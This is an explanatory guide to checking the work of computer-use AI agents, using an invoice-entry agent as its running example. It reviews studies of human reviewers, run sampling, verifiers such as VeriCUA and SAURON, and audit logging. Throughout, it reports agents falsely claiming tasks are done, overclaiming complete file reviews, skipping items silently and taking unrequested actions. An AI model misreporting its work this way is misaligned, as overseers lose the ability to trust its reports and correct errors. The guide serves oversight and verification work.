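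| Summary | Wrong answers spotted | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 9.0 minutes |

These percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, so only six judgements separate the best summary from the worst. Readers also saw each summary with a different set of tasks, and the errors in some sets may have been easier to find. Readers of the list of requirements and assumptions took the most time and went back to the full record more often, so some of the list's advantage may have come from their longer review.

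Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But an agent can follow sensible steps and make an error in one of them. "Open the PDF, choose the supplier, type the amount, save" describes the invoice run whether the agent typed €1,840 or €1,480, so a reviewer who approves those steps hasn't checked the amount.

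An account of the process also covers only the pages the agent visited, so it can't show the reviewer a better source that the agent never opened. One participant preferred the list of requirements because it showed what the agent had failed to find, whereas the other two summaries gave an impression of confidence.

Supporting evidence could mislead people too. Some participants trusted an answer because every point had a screenshot, even though they hadn't opened all the screenshots or had overlooked the detail that mattered.

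Professional developers rely on similar shortcuts. Several interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. Others took passed tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the output for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know well, where they were least able to spot errors. At the invoice firm, a temporary worker who has never heard of Harlow Supplies Hire would have no reason to question that name in the supplier field.

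A written explanation from the agent is not a reliable remedy. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman et al., 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a program's result. The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about as well as guessing, and were similarly confident in both cases.

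Adding plain-language explanations brought no overall improvement. People judged less accurately with poor explanations than with good ones, and poor explanations made them more confident than no explanation did. The bookkeeper therefore shouldn't rely on the agent's reasoning to decide whether an entry is right.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full record. Clicking a list item took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

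The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual results and corrects for small samples. They treated 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Measure | Ordinary record | Linked list | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | -0.65 |
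| Correct judgements, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The linked list added two correct judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers. With the linked list, people found each error about 40 seconds faster, but they didn't find more errors, and they were more confident about the 11 they missed.

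With so few judgements, even these differences are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saving extends past zero, to 0.12, so there may be no real saving. The interval for the increase in confidence starts at 0.01, just above zero.

The list showed a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's record described as met, even if the agent was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these prominent ticks may have reassured participants, which may explain some of the added confidence. Participants also tended to check the parts where it was easy to tell right from wrong, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

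The user study in *HANSEL* had a similar result. Its 14 participants checked web agents' answers with either an ordinary interface or one that reopened the pages the answer depended on. When participants reached the correct answer, the reopened pages cut their average time from 168 to 130 seconds. Average confidence across all tasks rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants found the right one in 19 of 28 cases with the reopened pages and 17 of 28 without them, a difference too small to show that the reopened pages helped.

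All the participants in the Magentic-UI studies worked for one large technology firm and had some experience with agents. The second study used runs by GPT-4o and the third used GPT-5, both much older than today's leading models. A current agent would probably make fewer of these errors, but a reviewer might then expect them less. The tasks in the second and third studies were web research questions, and participants had no answer sheet. The bookkeeper can check each amount against the PDF, so the 13 out of 24 figure is not an estimate of how many wrong invoice entries the bookkeeper would catch.

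### Errors that pass the automatic checks

In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the 36 participants knew that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. They still found and fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects, the errors that passed those checks. Participants easily spotted the visible failures, which came with failed checks and a comment describing the problem, but there is no matching percentage for these. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants didn't fix the silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

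Most of them had made some effort to check the code. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop is between the first two rows. In many of these tasks, people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work, without deciding what might be wrong.

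One task shows why that wasn't enough. The program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't necessarily reveal this. A participant could find the bug by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have totaled zero.

The invoice run includes one credit note, which a supplier sends to reduce what the firm owes. If the agent enters it as an ordinary invoice, the firm's recorded debt goes up instead of down. The bookkeeper could check the 39 ordinary invoices that evening and still not know whether the agent had handled the credit note correctly.

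Participants' success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Practice may account for some of the improvement. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people, but it suggests that the bookkeeper shouldn't rely on a failure they saw last week to keep them attentive this week.

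When an agent operates a screen, the reviewer needs to look for specific errors. An invoice entry can pass every automatic check and still be wrong, and a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have missed something.

The 39% figure itself doesn't apply to the bookkeeper. Success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and advanced programmers did much better than beginners. Comparing an amount with a PDF is also simpler than finding a fault in code. But a programmer can run the code again with different inputs, while the bookkeeper can't repeat the evening's run and has to work from the entries and the run record.

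### Reviewing one invoice run

These findings suggest that in the morning review, the reviewer should first write down the requirements, then check the result, list the agent's assumptions, and open the screenshots for the steps that decided the outcome. The studies didn't test this procedure as a whole, but it addresses the mistakes their participants made.

#### Write the requirements first

The bookkeeper should write the requirements before reading the agent's message. Otherwise, it is easy to lower the standard to fit the result, as the participant with five of the six recipes did. For the invoice run, the list could be:

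- Every PDF from that day has exactly one entry.
- The supplier, invoice number, date, amount and tax match the PDF.
- Every entry has the right status, either draft or posted.
- The agent has changed nothing else, such as a supplier's bank details.

The same list will do for every evening, with additions when a new kind of error turns up.

#### Check the result

The bookkeeper then compares the entries in the accounting program with the PDFs. They should tick off each requirement themselves rather than copy the ticks from the agent's report. At 30 seconds per invoice, checking 40 invoices takes 20 minutes. A separate program could do some of the comparison.

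Suppose the review finds three problems. A €1,840 invoice was entered as €1,480, an invoice from Harlow Supplies was entered under Harlow Supplies Hire, and there are only 39 entries for 40 PDFs. The agent still reported "All 40 invoices entered".

#### List the agent's assumptions

An assumption is a choice the agent made because neither the instructions nor the invoice gave the answer. The agent's written reasoning may mention some of these choices but probably won't list them all. A better way for the bookkeeper to find them is to pick out the unusual PDFs and consider what the agent had to decide for each one.

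| Matter left open | What the agent did | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Two suppliers' names begin with "Harlow Supplies" | Accepted the accounting program's first suggestion | No |
| An invoice shows both an issue date and a delivery date | Used the issue date | Yes |
| One PDF is a credit note | Entered it as an ordinary invoice | No |
| One invoice has no number | Skipped it without mentioning it | No |

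The credit note is a fourth problem. The comparison with the PDFs missed it because the supplier, number, date, amount and tax all matched, and only the entry type was wrong. The bookkeeper should add entry type to the list of requirements.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewers need to know about important decisions an agent made on its own, along with the evidence for them. In one of its examples, an agent leaves incomplete records out of an analysis, which may be reasonable but changes what the result covers. Skipping the invoice without a number might also be the right decision, but the reviewer still needs to know about it because the supplier expects payment.

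#### Open the screenshots that decide the matter

The bookkeeper needs the screenshots only at this point, and only a few of them. HANSEL examined 96 web-agent runs and found that they averaged about 12 steps, of which only three were needed to trace or verify the answer. The rest were mostly navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

For an invoice entry, three images will usually be enough: the PDF as the model received it, the completed form before the agent clicked Save, and the screen afterwards. To investigate four problems, the bookkeeper would open about a dozen images instead of following all 480 actions.

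The screenshot of the €1,840 invoice PDF shows whether the amount was legible. If it was blurred or cut off, other invoices with the same layout could have the same problem. The skipped invoice may have no screenshot of a form, in which case the useful screenshot is the last one before the agent moved on to the next PDF.

#### Look for other entries with the same cause

After correcting the four entries, the bookkeeper should check the books for all suppliers whose names begin alike. The supplier list could have caused the same error with any two of them on any earlier evening, so the Harlow entry may not be the only one.

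If the agent makes the corrections, someone has to check more than the corrected fields. Developers in the interview study felt they had to review all the code again after each fix, because the agent might have made unnecessary changes elsewhere. At the invoice firm, the bookkeeper can probably correct four entries more quickly and safely by hand.

### Sampling when there are too many runs to read

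An operator with 200 runs a day has 1,000 to review after five days. People in the linked-list study took about four minutes per answer. If each run took that long to review, all 1,000 would take about 67 hours, and a 5% sample of 50 runs would take three hours and twenty minutes.

Such a sample can easily miss a rare error. FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), a table from the US Food Safety and Inspection Service, gives the formula for the chance of finding at least one violation:

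p = 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ

Here v is the share of items with the violation and n is the number of items in a random sample. Suppose 1% of runs contain an error and a reviewer samples 50 of them at random. Each sampled run has a 99% chance of being free of the error, so the chance that all 50 are free of it is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. The chance that the sample includes at least one faulty run is therefore 39.5%.

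The formula assumes independent draws. If the operator draws 50 different runs from 1,000 that include ten faulty ones, the chance of drawing at least one faulty run is slightly higher, at 40.3%. Either way, the sample will probably contain no faulty runs.

| Runs read | Chance of including a faulty run if 1% are faulty | If 5% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.4% |
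| 300 | 95.1% | Over 99.9% |

The chance that a sample includes a faulty run depends far more on the number of runs sampled than on the percentage. If 1% of runs are faulty, a 5% sample of 10,000 runs contains 500 runs and has a 99% chance of including a faulty one. A 5% sample of 100 runs contains only five and has about a 5% chance. Checking 5% of runs can therefore be thorough for a large operator but almost useless for a small one.

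The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises the error. If they notice it in only half of the faulty runs they read, the chance of catching it in a sample of 50 runs falls from about 40% to 22%. The operator can estimate how often the reviewer notices errors by including a few old runs with known errors in the sample, without telling the reviewer which ones they are. If the reviewer misses most of them, improving the review will help more than enlarging the sample.

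A clean sample doesn't show that every run was correct. According to the FSIS table, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one violation if 5% of the items have one. An operator who finds no errors in 59 runs therefore has good reason to think that fewer than 5% of all runs are faulty, but can't rule out a rate of 1%.

#### Combining high-risk runs with a random sample

Reviewers who choose runs purely at random spend most of their time on ordinary ones. Bank examiners face a similar problem with loans. They can use their judgement to choose items that let them concentrate on known or likely risks, according to *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator.

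In one example, bank examiners want to know whether any of 100 loans are misclassified. They check all four loans in the two highest-risk groups and ten from each of the other two groups. All four high-risk loans are misclassified, as is one of the other twenty. The examiners can report five errors in the 24 loans they checked, but they must not conclude that about a fifth of all 100 loans are misclassified, because they deliberately included all the loans most likely to be misclassified.

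For invoice runs, the operator could read every run that involved a new supplier, a credit note, an unusually large amount or a question from the agent. A long gap in the log is also a good reason to open a run. The operator should then read a random sample of the remaining runs, which gives some chance of catching errors that nobody thought to look for. The operator should pick these with a random number generator, because a reviewer who always takes the first run of the day would miss a problem that appears only in long evening sessions.

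The operator should keep the two sets of results separate, since only the random sample can be used to estimate an error rate, and only for the runs it was drawn from. The OCC also asks examiners to document which items they chose, how they chose them and what they found. If the operator kept the same notes, a colleague could later tell whether anyone had reviewed a particular run.

When a sample turns up an error, looking for its cause is often quicker than reading more runs at random. The OCC tells examiners to look for the root cause and to consider whether errors that seem isolated have the same cause. If the supplier list caused the error, the operator can search all 1,000 runs for suppliers with similar names and read the matching runs first.

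The OCC's rule of thumb is to use its random sampling methods only for groups of about 100 items or more. The small firm has only 40 invoices, so the bookkeeper can compare all of them with the PDFs in 20 minutes an evening. A larger operator has to draw its sample before the evidence expires. Copilot Studio keeps detailed logs and replay images for seven days by default, so Monday's are still available for a sample drawn on Friday but not for one drawn at the end of the month.

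## Checking the agent's report against the machine

A reviewer can open the right run and still miss an error if the record shows a correct entry that was never saved. Suppose the fortieth invoice is for €612. The agent fills in every field correctly and, at 20:31:08, clicks where the Save button normally is. The accounting program is still looking up the supplier's tax number and doesn't respond to the click. The completed form stays on the screen, the agent reports "All 40 invoices entered", and the unsaved entry is lost when the PC restarts overnight.

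### Asserted and attested evidence

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether an agent has finished its task. The paper distinguishes "asserted" evidence, which records only what the agent intended or claimed, from "attested" evidence, which is an observation of the actual state of the task, such as a stored file, a database record or a screenshot taken after an action. Asserted evidence can suggest where to look, but it can't establish on its own that the agent met a requirement.

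They also separate persistent evidence, which comes from stored data, from volatile evidence, such as whatever happens to be on the screen.

| Evidence about the €612 invoice | Label | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The message "All 40 invoices entered" | Asserted | The agent reported success |
| Log entry for the click at 20:31:08, marked "Done" | Asserted | The harness sent the click |
| Screenshot from before the click | Asserted, as evidence of saving | The agent was about to save a correct form |
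| Screenshot from after the click | Attested, volatile | The form was still open, with the right values |
| Database query that finds no such entry | Attested, persistent | The books don't contain the invoice |

In the harness described in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), a tick beside an action has the same limited meaning as "Done" in the action log. The agent can check a saved spreadsheet by reading the cell values from the file on disk.

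### How often "done" is wrong

*CURA* (2026) compares two agents on the same 361 computer tasks. When the stronger agent reported that it had finished, it was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the weaker agent. However, the weaker agent reported failure in 142 runs, while the stronger one never did. A firm that switches to a better model may therefore get fewer errors but also fewer warnings about them.

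How often agents falsely report success also depends on the kind of work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines 1,730 failed runs by customer-service agents. The agent falsely reported success in 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, but only 3% of the failed telecom runs.

Agents sometimes make false reports because the software gave them misleading information. In a test described in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), an agent submitted a product return, received a forged success response, and declared the task finished without checking the order status. Similarly, an accounting program could display "Saved" and then fail to store the entry.

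An agent can also do the work properly in the wrong place. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes one that passed 225 tests, uploaded its code to a different location from the one the user's request depended on, and reported "Done". The invoice agent would make the same kind of mistake if it entered forty correct invoices in last year's company file.

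Sometimes the agent's own log is enough to disprove its report. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and checked which files each agent had opened. Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even though reading a single line unique to a file was enough for it to count. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

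The bookkeeper can use the same check before opening the accounting program. If the log shows that the agent opened only 39 of the 40 PDFs, the report is false. If it shows all 40, the bookkeeper still has to check the entries.

### VeriCUA step by step

VeriCUA is itself an AI agent, but its job is to inspect. It starts after the first agent has stopped and can work on the live machine or from a recording. On a live machine, it would check the invoice run like this:

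1. **Inspect the context.** VeriCUA finds out which programs are installed, where they keep their data and how their databases are organised. For the invoice run, it would look for the company file and the table of purchase invoices.
2. **Write the requirements.** It turns the task into separate conditions that it can check, such as "each PDF has exactly one new entry". Each is either hard, meaning that the run fails without it, or soft. The developers tell the model not to add conditions that the task doesn't imply.
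3. **Gather evidence.** It chooses what to inspect for each requirement and uses the results to decide where to look next. It can take a new screenshot, read a file or query a database. Where possible, it checks each hard requirement in two different ways.
4. **Mark each requirement.** A requirement is "met" if at least one persistent, attested observation confirms it. It is "unmet" if two separate checks refute it. Otherwise, it is "unknown".
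5. **Decide or abstain.** The run succeeds if every hard requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. If some are unknown and none is unmet, VeriCUA gives no verdict.

Ordinary software, not the model, applies the rules in the last two steps. It also rejects any finding that cites a check VeriCUA never carried out, so the verifier can't support its conclusion with a made-up database query.

For the €612 invoice, VeriCUA might count the new entries and find 39, then search for the invoice number and find nothing. It would fail the run based on the two results together. If the database were locked and VeriCUA had only the screenshot of the completed form, it would still not know whether the requirement was met.

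A requirement such as "exactly one new entry" also catches extra work. In one Android test, a user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three and reported success. Two other automated checkers accepted the result, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media storage.

VeriCUA can make the same mistake as the agent it checks. If a blurred PDF makes €1,840 look like €1,480, both models may misread it, and the wrong amount in the books will then appear to match, so the bookkeeper should still compare a few amounts with the PDFs by eye.

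### What access to the machine adds

Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with two simpler methods on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. In one, a model saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. In the other, a model wrote a checking script for each task and ran it once with full access to the machine.

| Method | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it passed | Runs without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
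| Model with the final screenshot | 27.9% | 75.0% | None |
| Model-written script | 25.9% | 78.1% | None |
| VeriCUA | 13.9% | 71.3% | 22% |

The percentages count a run without a verdict as not passed, which helps VeriCUA in the first column and hurts it in the second. Across OSWorld and two other sets of tasks, VeriCUA rejected about 80% of false completion reports, more than either of the other methods.

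VeriCUA has both more evidence than the screenshot judge and a more careful procedure, so the fall from 27.9% to 13.9% can't be credited to machine access alone. The scripts had full access too, and they still passed 25.9% of failed runs. On a set of scientific programs, some looked for data in the wrong place because the model had written them without first inspecting the software.

A cleaner test on Android compared two versions of VeriCUA that differed only in the evidence they could use. One could inspect only the screen, and the other could also read files and databases.

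| Result on Android | Screen only | Screen, files and databases |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs passed | 3 of 41 | 3 of 41 |
| Successful runs passed | 57.6% | 87.9% |
| Runs with a verdict | 45% | 82% |

Reading stored data let VeriCUA confirm many more successful runs, which would leave the bookkeeper with fewer to check by hand. It didn't reduce the number of failed runs that VeriCUA wrongly accepted, but with only 41 failed runs, the test could easily have missed a modest improvement.

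In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on desktop tasks. Their verifier looks at the final screenshot first, then at earlier ones, and inspects the machine only if the screenshots are inconclusive. Without access to the machine, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.5%.

When they removed the verifier's tools separately, accuracy fell to 82.0% without the ability to run commands or code, and to 79.4% without the ability to click through the applications. That is encouraging for a firm whose accounting program has no accessible database, because someone can still open the list of invoices and check it.

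VeriCUA passed 28 OSWorld runs that the benchmark's official checks marked as failures, but the agent had succeeded in about 18 of them. VeriCUA's true error rate is therefore probably well below the published 13.9%. The other methods' rates may also be too high, but Sun and colleagues don't give corrected figures for them.

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having people judge 120 finished desktop runs. Programs that checked the state of each application matched the human verdict in 113 runs. A model given the screenshots and actions matched it in 95. Some of the model's mistakes came from details that are tiny on the screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells.

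These checking programs needed a lot of correction before they were reliable. During development, Wei and colleagues tried them on 450 simple tasks, and the checker was at fault in 76. A firm that writes its own check should therefore try it on a practice company file with a missing invoice, a duplicate and a wrong amount. A check that misses all three errors is worse than no check, because the bookkeeper may stop looking for them.

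### How many failed runs get through

To judge how far to trust a checker's pass, an operator needs to know how often the agent fails as well as what percentage of failed runs the checker passes. Suppose an operator has 1,000 runs, of which 400 failed, and the OSWorld rates apply.

| | Model with the final screenshot | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs passed | 400 × 27.9% = 112 | 400 × 13.9% = 56 |
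| Successful runs passed | 600 × 75.0% = 450 | 600 × 71.3% = 428 |
| All runs passed | 562 | 484 |
| Share of passed runs that failed | 112 ÷ 562 = 20% | 56 ÷ 484 = 12% |

Even with VeriCUA, roughly one in eight of the runs marked as successful would actually have failed. The operator would also have 516 runs that VeriCUA hadn't passed, and 172 of them would have succeeded. Someone would have to check or repeat those 516 runs, and repeating an invoice run that had succeeded could enter every invoice twice.

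With the same checkers and a different agent, a pass means something quite different:

| Failed runs out of 1,000 | Wrong passes, final screenshot | Wrong passes, VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 1% |
| 400 | 20% | 12% |
| 800 | 60% | 44% |

An operator therefore needs to estimate how often its own agent fails, for example by having a person check a random sample of its work against the books. The calculation also assumes that the checker does equally well on every kind of failure. If the invoice agent mostly fails by choosing the wrong supplier, the share of failures the checker misses could be much higher or lower than on OSWorld.

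### Judging a run from its recording

Often the machine is no longer available, or the operator never had permission to inspect it. VeriCUA can then work from the stored screenshots and action log, but these may not show whether the agent's report is correct. On WebArena, a set of website tasks, it couldn't settle 23% of runs from the recording. For these it used a quick judgement that the model had made before examining the run in detail.

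This version judged 82.7% of all the WebArena runs correctly, only slightly more than the best simpler judge, which got 81.3% right. It used 150,000 to 208,000 tokens per run, while checking a live Android device took about 39,000 tokens. A token is a short piece of text, and providers usually charge by the token. When the answer is in a database, a direct query can cost less than a long search through pictures.

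Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built their Universal Verifier for recordings of web tasks, as described in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. One model call writes the success criteria from the task alone, before the verifier sees the run. In earlier versions, the same call wrote the criteria and scored the run, and the model tended to choose criteria the agent had already met.

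The verifier then rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. It scores the run once from the actions and again with the screenshots. If the two scores differ, the agent may have claimed something that the screen didn't show. A separate step looks for actions nobody requested, such as adding a product to the cart when the user only wanted to compare delivery times. Checking one typical run with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls.

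Rosset and colleagues compared its verdicts with human judgements of two sets of runs, one of 140 and one of 106. It passed only 1% of the runs that people considered failures in the first set and 8% in the second. It also rejected 32% and 31% of the runs they considered successful, so an operator would have many false alarms to check.

They measured overall agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two judges will sometimes agree by chance:

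κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 80% of runs and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Question about the 106 runs | Verifier and people | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user get the result? | 0.58 | 0.53 to 0.57 |
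| Did the agent work well? | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.45 |

The verifier agreed with the human judges about as well as the judges agreed with each other, but both worked from the same recordings. If a form closes normally and the program then fails to store the entry, both the person and the verifier may call the run a success, and the 1% figure would not include that error.

#### Why judging the process is harder

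Rosset and colleagues judge the outcome (whether a reasonable user would consider the task done) separately from the process (how well the agent worked in the circumstances). An agent that finds the right product but can't buy it because the site requires a login gets full marks for process but fails on outcome.

The bookkeeper can judge the outcome of the invoice run by counting the entries, but two sensible people can judge the process differently. They might disagree about whether the agent should have tried again when the program froze, or about how serious it was to skip an invoice and report it.

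Human judges in the study scored the process from 0 to 1, and their scores differed by 0.21 on average. The researchers counted 0.8 or more as good, so scores of 0.75 and 0.85 counted as opposite verdicts. After the judges read the verifier's reasoning, the number of runs where they disagreed about the process fell only from 29 to 28, while disagreements about the outcome fell from 22 to 18.

The verifier's reasoning did lead people to change 34 individual judgements of the outcome, 31 of them from success to failure. One judge had passed an agent that found a list of maps but never gave it to the user, and reported learning to distinguish "found the info" from "delivered the info". People may have changed some judgements out of deference to the verifier, though this judge described going back to the screenshots.

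#### Why the final state isn't enough either

The books can't show every step the agent took. If the agent must open each PDF before typing the amount, the bookkeeper needs the action log to check that it did, because a correct entry looks the same whether or not the agent opened the PDF.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier called SAURON that uses both the log and the final state. In one example, an agent updated a spending report and replied that it was done. A reviewer could find the discrepancy only by comparing the saved report, which gave an Amazon total of $1,147, with the log, which showed that the agent had retrieved account data with a total of $1,832.48.

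SAURON's F1 score was 0.96 with the log and 0.15 lower without it. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of failures a checker finds with the share of its warnings that are right. The researchers also planted "silent write failures", in which an action appears in the log but changes nothing on the machine, as with the €612 invoice. SAURON caught all of them without a false alarm. Two other verifiers that had the full log raised more alarms on the correct runs than on the faulty ones.

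Grading 100 runs with SAURON cost about $298, or about $3 a run. That may be worthwhile for a long task, but a bookkeeper who can compare 40 invoices in 20 minutes might not want to pay it every evening.

### Checking old runs against a new rule

Suppose the firm decides that the agent may no longer enter invoices from suppliers who aren't on file, and wants to know how often it has already done so. Someone would have to go through every stored run again, and do the same for each new rule.

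*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) suggests keeping a ledger for each run. A model reads the full record once and writes the ledger, a short factual account of what the agent did, without knowing which rules anyone will later check. Another model then checks each new rule against the ledger alone.

In their main test, checking eight rules took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens per run with a ledger, including the tokens used to write it, and 240,000 with the full record. The ledger used fewer tokens in total once there were at least two rules to check. This saving depends on the rules arriving one at a time, because a model can check several rules in a single reading of the full record.

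Nagarajan and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the checker gives a higher suspicion score to a run that broke the rule than to one that didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the checker looked for | Ledger | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Email to anyone the user hadn't mentioned | 0.840 | 0.591 |
| Sabotage in computer-use runs | 0.770 | 0.896 |

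The same small model did the checking in both columns. A short ledger can make an email's recipients easier to find than a long record does. But in the computer-use runs, much of the evidence was in file contents and command output, which the ledgers often left out. The model also did worse with ledgers on rules about the content of messages.

A ledger can be used to check a rule only if it records the details the rule depends on. One ledger in the study reduced ten purchases to a single line and left out an amount that a spending rule depended on. Similarly, the entry "Entered 40 invoices" could not be used to check a limit of €1,000 per invoice. For simple rules about one action, a script that lists every logged action with its details did better than a written ledger on two of the three benchmarks. The firm could use such a script if its log includes the text the agent typed.

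A ledger is also only as reliable as the record it is based on. If the record doesn't show that the €612 invoice was missing from the books, the ledger will probably list it as entered. Nagarajan and colleagues advise organisations to keep the original records, restrict access to ledgers as strictly as to the originals, and have a person read the original before any serious decision. Keeping Copilot Studio's detailed logs requires changing the default retention period of seven days.

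### What a check of the machine requires

**Access rights.** In the Android tests, VeriCUA had root access, or unrestricted control of the device. Few firms would want to give a second AI agent that much power over the PC that holds their books. A separate login that can read invoices but not change them would be enough for most of the checks here. If the accounting program doesn't offer one, the bookkeeper can export the evening's entries and let the checker work on that file.

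VeriCUA accepts only commands from a fixed list of read operations, and it compares the stored data it inspects before and after the check to make sure nothing has changed. A checker that clicks through the accounting program needs similar care, because it could change an entry by accident.

**A check can give the wrong result if the machine's state changes after the run.** If the bookkeeper corrects three of the agent's entries at eight and the check runs at nine, the check will pass work that the agent got wrong. A late check can also attribute a colleague's mistake to the agent. Sun and colleagues avoided this on Android by saving a snapshot of the device after each run, which took about fifteen seconds to load. Cui and colleagues warn that restoring a whole virtual machine is slow and takes a lot of storage.

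The invoice firm could back up its company file before and after each run. Comparing the two copies would show what had changed, including any supplier's bank details. Without the earlier copy, the bookkeeper could see the current account number but couldn't tell whether the agent had changed it.

A check can hide the agent's failure if it changes the machine before inspecting it. OpenComputer's test software tries to save open work in some applications before it inspects them. Doing the same on the office PC could save the €612 invoice and make it look as though the agent had saved it. The firm should take its second backup before anyone touches the open form.

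**Effects outside the machine.** If the agent emails a supplier, the office PC may show the message in the "Sent" folder. This is good evidence that the mail program handled the message, but not that it reached the supplier. The same limit applies to an order on a supplier's website or a payment, which the firm has to confirm with the bank. The desktop tests by Cui and colleagues left out tasks involving Google Drive, so their results provide little evidence about files the agent changes in an online service.

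Restoring the PC from a backup won't recall an email or a payment either, so these steps need approval beforehand.

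## Establishing who is answerable for what the agent did

Suppose the morning review missed the €1,480 entry and the firm paid that amount. Six weeks after the run, Harlow Supplies writes that €360 of its €1,840 invoice is still unpaid. The firm owes Harlow the money whether the agent, the accounting program or an employee made the mistake. The firm also needs to find out whose decision let the error through, or it could happen again.

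### From the entry back to a person

The accounting program shows that the login "invoice-agent" saved the entry at 19:43. If the firm uses Copilot Studio, the bookkeeper can trace the entry further by answering five questions.

| Question | Where to look | Why the answer may be incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Which run was it? | The run on that PC at 19:43 | A person may have used the same PC and login that evening |
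| Whose instruction was it? | The instruction text stored with the run | The text doesn't show who wrote it |
| Whose login did the agent use? | The machine login and credentials in the advanced log | Several people may be able to use that login |
| Who approved the step? | Requests to a reviewer, and the replies | One approval may cover many invoices the reviewer never saw |
| Which settings applied? | Administrative events in Purview | They may not include the earlier wording |

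Suppose all these records survive. They show that nobody else used the PC that evening and that the agent sent no questions to a reviewer. They also show that the IT consultant who maintains the agent published a new version three days before the run, without the earlier instruction to compare the amount with the PDF before saving.

Three people may be answerable for what the agent did. The consultant removed a safeguard, the owner let the agent run unattended, and the bookkeeper had the job of checking the entries the next morning. No one can determine from the log how much responsibility each of them bears, because that depends on what the firm had asked each of them to do. A firm should therefore write down these duties before the agent's first run.

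The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often treat an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention and where a problem goes next. Half a page would be enough for the invoice firm. The firm should also save a dated copy of the agent's settings whenever someone changes them, because the stored instruction text doesn't cover everything.

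Nian and colleagues describe responsibility as a chain that can run from a user through an agent and its tools to an outside service, sometimes with a human approval along the way. They measure attribution as the share of actions for which the record contains the whole chain. If the log gives the invoice-agent login for all 480 actions but never identifies the person who set up the run, it scores zero, because the chain is incomplete for every action.

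The logging software they tested had a similar gap. It recorded which component made each call and in which session, but only part of the chain of people and agents behind the call. They also have not yet audited a deployed system all the way from a known violation to a finding of responsibility.

### Whose login the agent uses

By default, Copilot Studio's computer use tool signs in to the PC with credentials provided by the maker, the person who built the agent. Microsoft's *Automate web and desktop apps with computer use (preview)* describes this as suitable for autonomous agents, but warns that anyone who uses a shared agent can act with the maker's access on that machine.

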